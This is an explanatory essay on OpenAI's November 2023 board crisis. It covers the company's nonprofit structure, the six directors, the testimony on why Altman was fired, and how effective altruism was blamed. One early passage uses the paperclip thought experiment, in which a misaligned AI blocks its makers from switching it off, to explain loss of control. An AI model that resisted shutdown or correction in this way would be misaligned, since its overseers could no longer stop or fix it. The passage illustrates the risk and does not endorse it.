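# The November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis and the Stigma on "Doomer" Concern

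## OpenAI, AI risk and its critics before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. In public the board offered little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many investors, executives and journalists blamed effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and that has funded much work on the dangers of AI. They said effective altruists on the board had removed Altman because they feared an AI catastrophe.

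Critics of such fears use the word "doomer" for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. If the board crisis made that label damaging, the heads of AI companies had a reason to stop talking about certain dangers. It is hard to judge whether they did without knowing how people viewed AI risk as of 16 November 2023. At that time, talk of AI catastrophe was both more respectable and more contested than later retellings suggest.

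### The danger in question

Doomers worry above all about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The standard example, which also appears in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. Its makers wanted a profitable factory, but they gave the machine no reason to value anything except paperclips, so it turns steel into paperclips, then cars, farmland and whatever else it can reach. When the makers try to switch it off, it blocks them because it could no longer make paperclips. This is an example of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

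The paperclip example illustrates how a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could cause catastrophe without malice, though it is not a literal prediction. A misaligned system is a faulty product as long as its owners can shut it down. If they cannot, and it is powerful enough, it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misuse is a different worry, because an AI system that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants. A company leader can therefore speak freely about terrorists using AI without ever mentioning misalignment.

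### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI owes its unusual structure to worries about AI risk. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes a 2015 message in which Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. In *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published in Platformer during the crisis, the journalist Casey Newton recounted why the founders chose a nonprofit. They saw no feasible way to start a government project, and a venture-backed startup would have left superintelligence in the hands of a single profit-seeking firm.

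OpenAI's founders had hoped to raise $1 billion, but donors gave $130.5 million. Short of money, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary underneath the nonprofit in 2019, in which investors could buy stakes. Their returns were capped at up to a hundred times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. On its website, OpenAI advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the subsidiary's obligations to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.

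OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in another's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing and help the rival. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. A company might not keep such a promise, but the Charter made fear of a reckless race OpenAI's official doctrine, so the idea did not have to come from an outside movement.

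Altman described the arrangement as a virtue. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business, that each director's duty was to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Microsoft, the largest of those investors, had no seat on the board and would have no claim on AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

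In June 2023, Sam Altman said one reason not to take OpenAI public was that a company developing superintelligence would probably make decisions that public investors would find very strange (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). When an interviewer asked whether the world should trust him, Altman replied that it should not trust any one person, and said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important" (Fast Company Middle East).

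OpenAI's board could fire its CEO without anyone's permission. The company's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director with no warning and no formal meeting. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) describes what this meant for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion and learned of the firing a minute before the public did. Shareholders in a normal company can vote directors out, but OpenAI's investors could not. They could not easily go to court either, since generally only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its directors' duties. The investors' leverage was their money and, in Microsoft's case, the computers on which OpenAI's systems ran.

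OpenAI had this structure in 2023 but replaced it in October 2025. Its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the newly renamed OpenAI Foundation, according to the company's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*.

### The six directors

Six people sat on the board when it fired Altman. Three worked for OpenAI and three did not.

| Director | Position | Ties to EA |
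|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None known |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | None known |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | None known |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website; director from 2018 | None known |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; director from 2018 | Board of Effective Ventures; advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
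| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; director from 2021 | Former employee of Open Philanthropy; advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |

LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, lists McCauley as a board member of Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Both are central institutions of effective altruism (EA), so her tie to the movement was close. D'Angelo, by contrast, never explicitly identified with EA or the AI risk movement, according to a passage from Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in EA, that is preserved on the wiki page *Tasha McCauley*.

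The history of Toner's seat goes back to March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation with deep roots in EA, announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). Under the deal, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first approached the foundation about funding for safety research. The foundation hoped that the grant would, among other benefits, give work on AI risk more "legitimacy". It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief competitors, and Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing that conflict of interest.

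Toner had joined the board in September 2021. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber inferred from the timing and her earlier job at Open Philanthropy that Karnofsky had picked her to inherit his seat. Loeber wrote the day after the firing and had little sympathy for Toner or McCauley. A reader commented that the foundation's claim to a seat ran for only three years and had long since expired. Karnofsky may well have recommended Toner, but that would not mean the foundation owned the seat, and Loeber produced no document showing that it did.

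Loeber's dates are more useful than his inference. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in January, Shivon Zilis, an executive close to Elon Musk, in March, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, in July. Nobody replaced them. Altman had told the Senate that the board "remains majority independent". If independent members are those who didn't work for OpenAI, this stopped being true in July, when Hurd's departure left three employees and three outsiders.

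The board's shrinking from nine directors to six also reduced the majority needed for a firing from five votes to four. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed, which seems right. But the vote count also makes it harder to blame EA, because Toner and McCauley had only two votes and needed two more from people with no known tie to the movement.

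### Extinction as a respectable subject

In 2023 a chief executive could speak about human extinction and remain in good standing, and OpenAI raised the subject on its own website. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, the company acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but said "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It also wrote, "A misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world." OpenAI evidently saw no need to choose between such warnings and optimism, since the same text is hopeful about abundance and scientific discovery.

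The high point came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did the chief executives of Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Inflection AI (Mustafa Suleyman) and Stability AI (Emad Mostaque). OpenAI's Sutskever and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signers at more than 350. The announcement post *Statement on AI Extinction* named Meta as a notable absence.

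These signatures show that the leaders of competing companies expected little harm from signing a statement that used the word "extinction". Investors do not seem to have punished Altman for signing, since by the autumn they were prepared to value OpenAI at close to $90 billion. The signatures are weaker evidence about attitudes to misaligned AI in particular, because the statement doesn't say how AI would cause extinction. Someone who worried only about people using AI to engineer pandemics could have signed it sincerely.

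The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement on AI risk by observing that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and it hoped to make this easier. Some people were therefore reluctant to speak before the board fired Altman, so an executive's reluctance in 2024 is not by itself evidence of the crisis's effect.

Governments were also paying attention to AI risk. President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. On 2 November, fifteen days before OpenAI's board fired him, Altman was at Bletchley Park in England for the first global summit on AI safety.

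### The backlash before the crisis

Many people in the field thought these fears were nonsense. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) divided the argument into two schools. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about the danger, represented those who fear that people will accidentally build an all-powerful AI. Yann LeCun, a researcher of similar standing at Meta, led those who think the danger is exaggerated. Some critics also saw self-interest in the warnings. In their view, a chief executive who warned of extinction was advertising his product and asking for a monopoly. If governments came to believe that AI was too dangerous for all but a few large firms, those firms could help write the rules and keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

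That is a criticism of companies, and it can be made against an executive whether or not he has any connection to effective altruism. EA had a separate problem in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's most famous donor, who had said he pursued wealth so that he could give more away. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day Altman was at Bletchley. Newton wrote that EA's reputation had "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes in 2022, a year before the board crisis.

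The damage from FTX could spread to AI safety, even though FTX had nothing to do with whether AI systems can be controlled. EA groups had been among the first to fund research on the long-term dangers of AI, and outsiders often failed to tell effective altruism and AI safety apart. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay from just after the crisis that is scathing about nearly everyone involved, says that "effective altruists" had become one synonym for "AI safety" advocates or "AI doomers". It adds in a footnote that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists.

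Effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew up online in 2022 as a parody of EA and a reply to it. Its followers want technology, and AI above all, developed as fast as possible. An early post setting out its principles borrowed from thermodynamics to argue that the universe favours growth, and disclaimed any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning human bodies. The post's moral claim was that the benefits of faster progress are so large that slowing it down is the real harm. On this view, people who urge caution are doing damage, and e/acc also called them "decels", short for decelerationists.

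For a while this was a subculture of social media. It gained a powerful ally in October 2023, when Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI but had no say over its board. He praised a "techno-capital machine" that would carry humanity upward if people left it alone. He listed "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names for what he called a campaign against technology. He also argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this a form of murder.

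A leading investor was already comparing advocates of caution to murderers a month before the board acted, so any later attack of this sort by a venture capitalist should be compared with what came before the crisis. But the manifesto and e/acc had a limited audience until the crisis. According to *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream only with Altman's removal and return.

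### What would count as a stigma

The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan defined stigma in their 2001 article "Conceptualizing Stigma", and their definition, now a standard one, is narrower than the everyday sense of a bad name. People first single out a difference and label it. They link the label to undesirable traits, forming a stereotype, and separate "us" from "them". Those who carry the label then lose status and suffer discrimination, for instance when they look for work or housing. All of this depends on power. Link and Phelan imagine psychiatric patients who label some of the staff "pill pushers", think badly of them and avoid them. The staff do not become a stigmatized group, because the patients lack the power to disadvantage them.

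The sociologist Erving Goffman observed in *Stigma* (1963) that stigma can spread to people who don't bear the mark themselves. A convict's family, for example, shares some of the convict's disgrace. Goffman called this courtesy stigma, also known as stigma by association. He also distinguished people whose mark is visible from those who can hide it and therefore put effort into managing what others know. An opinion about misaligned AI is very easy to hide, because anyone who expects to be penalized for voicing it can talk about something else.

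By early November 2023, several parts of the stigma were in place. "Doomer" and "decel" were common labels online, Andreessen and others had associated them with ugly traits, and people had begun to talk of rival camps. FTX had disgraced EA, and that disgrace could spread by association. But there is little sign that any head of an AI company had lost money, staff or access for warning about extinction, and investors and governments were courting the most prominent of them.

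Stigma is also different from disagreement. An investor who studies the case that AI could be misaligned, finds it weak and declines to fund a company built on it is only disagreeing. People stigmatize the concern when they dismiss the argument because of its label before hearing it, or when they apply the label to people who never made the argument.

The claim that the board crisis created such a cost is really a chain of four claims, and each could fail while the others stand:

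1. People read the firing as the work of directors who feared an AI catastrophe. The reading could have had its effects even if it was false.
2. That reading spread beyond OpenAI to the investors, journalists and officials whose opinion matters to a company.
3. The doomer label acquired a price, in money, staff or political influence, that it did not have before 17 November 2023.
4. Executives changed how they spoke about misaligned AI because of that price, and not because of FTX, the accelerationists or the ordinary pressure of having a product to sell.

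## Why the board fired Altman

After OpenAI's board fired Altman, some investors grew wary of people who feared an AI catastrophe. The firing justified their wariness only if the directors acted because they thought OpenAI was about to build something catastrophic.

People who discuss the firing tend to merge three motives. The first is the belief that Altman lied to directors and executives. The second is the complaint that he misinformed the board about whether new models had passed required safety reviews. The third is fear of a dangerous AI system that OpenAI already had or would soon build. These motives can exist separately. A board has reason to fire a chief executive who lies about a safety review even if the model is harmless, and it could fear a model even if the chief executive is honest.

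Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk co-founded the company and left its board in 2018. The main figures in the crisis gave sworn depositions in 2025, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in the spring of 2026. The evidence that the directors distrusted Altman is overwhelming. There is good evidence that safety procedures were part of the reason, and almost none that any AI system had frightened the directors.

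### The board's explanation

On 16 November 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. On 19 November they added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They did not mention a dangerous model in either statement.

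These statements are valuable evidence because the directors wrote them before they could know which explanation would embarrass them. But boards often use bland language when they fire someone, and a board that feared its own company's product might well keep quiet about it.

Early accounts also hinted at a safety dispute. People with knowledge of the situation told reporters that OpenAI's staff had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting after the firing, Sutskever said that the board had been "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Listeners who already suspected a safety panic could take this as confirmation, but the remark would also fit the removal of a chief executive whose word the directors no longer trusted.

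Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch whom the directors appointed interim chief executive that weekend, publicly denied that they had fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Shear had taken no part in the decision, so he could only repeat what others had told him, and his denial of a "specific" disagreement does not rule out a more general unease. Still, the directors had just chosen him, and he had little reason to misrepresent them.

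### Sutskever's memos

The most important document from before the firing is a memo by Sutskever, who described its origins in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had been discussing Altman's conduct with the three directors who did not work for OpenAI, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then compiled a 52-page memo, which opened with the charge that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He sent it to the three directors in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he learned of them. Sutskever testified that he had considered "termination" the appropriate action.

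Some reports say the whole dossier was about 70 pages. That count probably includes a similar memo about Brockman that Sutskever also sent the board, though this is an inference.

OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through several sections of the memo on Altman. One section, titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", concerned safety. Mira is Murati, Jason is the OpenAI lawyer Jason Kwon, and the DSB is the internal deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. The other sections were about management. In them, Sutskever accused Altman of pitting Murati against Daniela Amodei, of failing to accept or reject Dario Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research, of telling Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, and of subtly retaliating against Murati after she criticized him.

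The memo has serious weaknesses as proof that Altman lied. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever never asked Kwon about the conversation attributed to him, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He also repeated, without checking it, a claim that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, at the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive. Sutskever said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

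Why the directors acted depends more on what they believed than on whether they were right. They had asked for evidence about Altman's conduct, and Sutskever sent it to them.

Sutskever also said in the deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He resisted the word "planning", since removal was not feasible for most of that time, and he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd in 2023 produced that majority. At the trial he confirmed that he had thought about it for a year or more, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His wish to remove Altman therefore goes back to 2022, so a sudden scare in the autumn of 2023 cannot explain it.

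This history fits poorly with the EA-coup account, the claim that effective altruists on the board fired Altman because they feared AI catastrophe. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever decided to confide his concerns. Murati supplied most of the documents, and D'Angelo probably asked for them. None of the three had known ties to EA.

Sutskever's lack of EA ties does not settle his motive, because a person can fear AI without belonging to EA. He is a good example, since he helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems and later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. His testimony is better evidence of his motive. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", safe AGI included. That is a complaint about how Altman ran OpenAI, and it would apply equally if the company had a different goal, such as curing cancer.

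By Monday 20 November, Sutskever "deeply" regretted his part in the firing, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). But he later testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, not because he had come to think Altman was honest. By May 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him reason to go easy on Altman, which makes his testimony against Altman more credible.

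### What the other witnesses said

Toner gave her first long account of the firing in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that for years Altman had obstructed the board by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying". She said the board took so long to act because he had an innocent explanation for each incident, but all four directors who fired him eventually concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

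Her later testimony under oath was much the same. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report her saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. The most detailed examples are in extracts from the 2025 depositions that Heath published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Three of Toner's examples have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous:

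- In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company Quora ran a product, Poe, that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. But the directors had already agreed on where to draw the line, which was close involvement with a company training advanced models of its own, and Quora was not doing that. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about how he communicated inside OpenAI. Toner later learned that he had never tried to resolve that problem. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove an increasingly active director.
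- Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, and had not told the board. The directors found out only after other investors questioned D'Angelo about the fund at a dinner. Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's political campaign while expecting him to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea.

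McCauley also told the court of "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he was telling them.

Murati is a useful witness because she had no vote and did not want the board to fire Altman. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and was the first to sign the staff letter demanding their resignation. Yet she testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. In her deposition she called her concerns "completely management related". A document from September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, supports this description. In it she complained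 of constant panic and shifting priorities, and of a fixation on reaching $100 million in revenue.

Altman denies that he was dishonest, and told the jury he believed himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Quartz (2026) reported that he also called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Murati's testimony supports him on the lack of justification. The directors had many grievances but told almost nobody what they were.

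By 2024, critics of Toner and McCauley had spent months blaming the firing on a fear of AI, so both women had an incentive to describe their motives as ordinary corporate governance. This would be a serious problem if their testimony were the only evidence, but it matches the board's statements from the weekend of the firing and a memo that Sutskever wrote before there was any public controversy, which he addressed to three readers and tried to keep secret.

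### The safety reviews

The dispute about honesty also involved AI safety, because several of the things the directors thought Altman had lied about were safety procedures. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that each of six incidents that a lawyer listed had contributed to the firing.

| Incident put to McCauley | About safety oversight? |
|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Yes |
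| He told the board that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model | Yes |
| He did not disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without the required safety board review | Yes |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | No |
| He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | No |
| He falsely claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, did not need safety board review | Yes |

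The deposition establishes that safety oversight was among McCauley's reasons. The count of four out of six should not be given too much weight, because the lawyer chose the incidents and McCauley only assented to them. The list omits Toner's stories about the startup fund and Hurd, and a lawyer with different aims could have drawn up one with less about safety.

The GPT-4 Turbo incident has the best support. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think the model needed to go through the deployment safety board, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Her testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's secondhand version because she took part in the conversation. McCauley also recalled seeing screenshots about the incident.

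The complaint was that a safety review existed and that Altman had given a false account of whether a model needed it or had passed it. Neither Murati nor McCauley testified that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, or that anyone in India had come to harm. At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that it needed none. He replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side, but he is right, because directors who cannot rely on what they hear about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, whatever they think of the current model.

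The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a similar case. Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without "any semblance of board communication". Zilis has close personal and business ties to Musk, so her evidence deserves some discount. But Toner also complained that she had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Both women objected to not being informed, and neither described ChatGPT itself as a threat.

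The dispute over the empty board seat was different because it concerned AI safety as well as Altman's candour. The board had considered four experts, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer. Toner testified that Altman stalled, helped to deadlock the board, and generally proposed people with a "commercial startup background" instead.

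The deadlock over new directors is probably the best evidence for the EA-coup account, since someone who already suspected Toner and McCauley of acting for a movement could see an attempt to pack the board with allies. But OpenAI's stated mission was to develop AGI safely, so wanting an AI safety expert on the board is hardly sinister. McCauley also described the deadlock modestly, as something that "exacerbated" concerns the directors already had.

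### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was furious. By Toner's account, he then lied to other directors to push her off the board, while they were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him.

Sutskever, who wrote the case for firing Altman, had sided with him about Toner's paper. In his deposition, Sutskever called the paper "strange" and said that publishing it as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's position with Altman and, at least at one point, supported her removal. His testimony does not fit an account of the firing as a clash over AI safety, in which Toner criticized OpenAI for haste, Altman tried to remove her, and her allies removed him first.

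Altman's conduct afterwards hurt him. McCauley confirmed that he had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously go. The directors could check this easily because McCauley was on the board with them. It gave them a new example of the behaviour they were already discussing, this time directed at the board itself.

Toner probably thought about keeping her seat, and that may also have been a motive. That motive would be self-defence rather than fear of AI, and it would not explain the other three directors' votes.

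### Q* and fear of what OpenAI was building

On 22 November 2023 Reuters published the most dramatic version of the claim that fear led to the firing. Its unnamed sources said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The report connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk was soon asking what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

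Later evidence gives very little support to the theory that a technological advance frightened the directors. Toner has disputed it, and none of McCauley's six incidents involves a discovery. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year, and he attributed the timing to the makeup of the board. Q* may well have alarmed some researchers, who may even have written to the directors about it, but there is no sign that this moved the directors to act.

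The trial offers only limited evidence on this point. As the court settled which questions about safety the lawyers could ask, Lopatto wrote in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live coverage, "Issues of extinction are excluded." Witnesses' silence on an excluded topic proves little, so the case against Q* rests mainly on Toner's denial, the older documents and the long history of Sutskever's discontent.

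A subtler version of the fear explanation is more plausible. The directors' beliefs about future machines, rather than fear of any particular one, may have made them less willing to put up with Altman. Some evidence supports this. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and that they did not want his "hand on agi". McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" just as doubts were growing about whether the board had any real oversight. By Toner's account, even D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after he saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, because the technology seemed to be advancing.

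Such beliefs probably played some part. But the relevant belief, that nobody should control AGI without effective supervision, was OpenAI's official position in 2023. Altman had called the board's power to fire him important, and in 2026 he testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Directors who took this position seriously had reason to see an unreliable chief executive as a problem, whether or not they were effective altruists.

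Toner made one remark that critics could fairly find alarming. After the firing, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it was "definitely" not true then. That same weekend, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Both episodes show how much Toner was prepared to give up after the firing, but because they came afterwards, they are poor evidence of why she and three others decided to fire Altman.

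### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the decision was not caused by worries about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers.

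There are good reasons not to accept this on OpenAI's word alone. The company released a summary but no written report, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. The committee belonged to a board that owed its existence to Altman's return, and OpenAI's announcement clearing the way for him to rejoin the board also expressed full confidence in him. OpenAI had products to sell and stood to benefit from a finding that safety was not the issue.

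McCauley had doubts about Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, who oversaw the review with the economist Larry Summers. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and McCauley recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, but said he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

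However, the summary partly supports the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and rationales, which means that the complaint about candour was the directors' real reason. It found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized them for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever also testified that the board had acted hastily.

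The central finding, a loss of trust, no longer depends on the committee's credibility, because Toner and McCauley described the same thing. Both lost their seats in the crisis and had no reason to protect Altman or the company that took him back.

The directors' testimony shows that they lost trust in Altman partly because they believed he had misled them about safety reviews. OpenAI left this out of the summary when it announced that the matter was closed. WilmerHale's finding fits the evidence well if "product safety" means the danger posed by a particular product, but a reader of the summary would naturally and wrongly conclude that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

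## How effective altruism came to be blamed

The directors had many reasons for distrusting Altman, but during the crisis they told the public almost none of them. They issued only two short statements, on Friday 17 and Sunday 19 November 2023, and outsiders had to guess at the rest. By Wednesday, when Altman had an agreement to return, many outsiders had come to believe that his firing was a coup by effective altruists.

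The account claims that the firing was a coup, that the plotters acted out of fear of AI, and that they were effective altruists. The first two claims were circulating within hours of the announcement. The third became a theme of press coverage after the weekend and has the least evidence.

### The first weekend

Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, posted one of the earliest explanations on Friday night. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* preserves her posts. Her sources said that Altman's pursuit of profit and the speed of development, which "could be seen as too risky", had put him at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. Swisher called the firing a "badly managed coup de Sam". One person "on the Sam side" also called it a "coup", while another source thought it was the right move.

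These posts describe the crisis as a conflict between safety and speed, and they don't mention effective altruism. People could reach that interpretation without drawing on the movement, since OpenAI's own Charter warns of a reckless race.

The directors removed Brockman as chair, and he then resigned as president. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, quoted him on Saturday as saying that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did". They may have used stronger language in private. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". Her account was secondhand, so it is weak evidence of the exact words. Even if the reports were accurate, the two men were accusing the directors of wickedness without mentioning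 their philosophy.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, however, told staff on Saturday that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from wrongdoing or any problem with how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. On Sunday, Shear also denied a specific dispute about safety. Platformer judged that the cumulative effect of such statements was "to all but exonerate Altman".

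Lightcap's note and Shear's post probably helped the EA-coup account, even though both men denied that safety was the reason for the firing. To readers who accepted that Altman had done nothing wrong with money, products or safety, his conduct didn't seem to explain the firing. Four people had apparently wrecked a company worth nearly $90 billion over a failure to communicate. It was natural to wonder what was wrong with them, and two belonged to a movement that many readers already associated with Sam Bankman-Fried.

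### Why the directors could not make their case

Much of the directors' evidence came from Murati and Sutskever, and neither would present it in public. Toner testified that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, apparently told them she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do so. According to Field, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

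Toner also complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. Murati's texts support part of this. In the early hours of Monday she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She may still have found the reasons inadequate, but she knew much more than the staff did.

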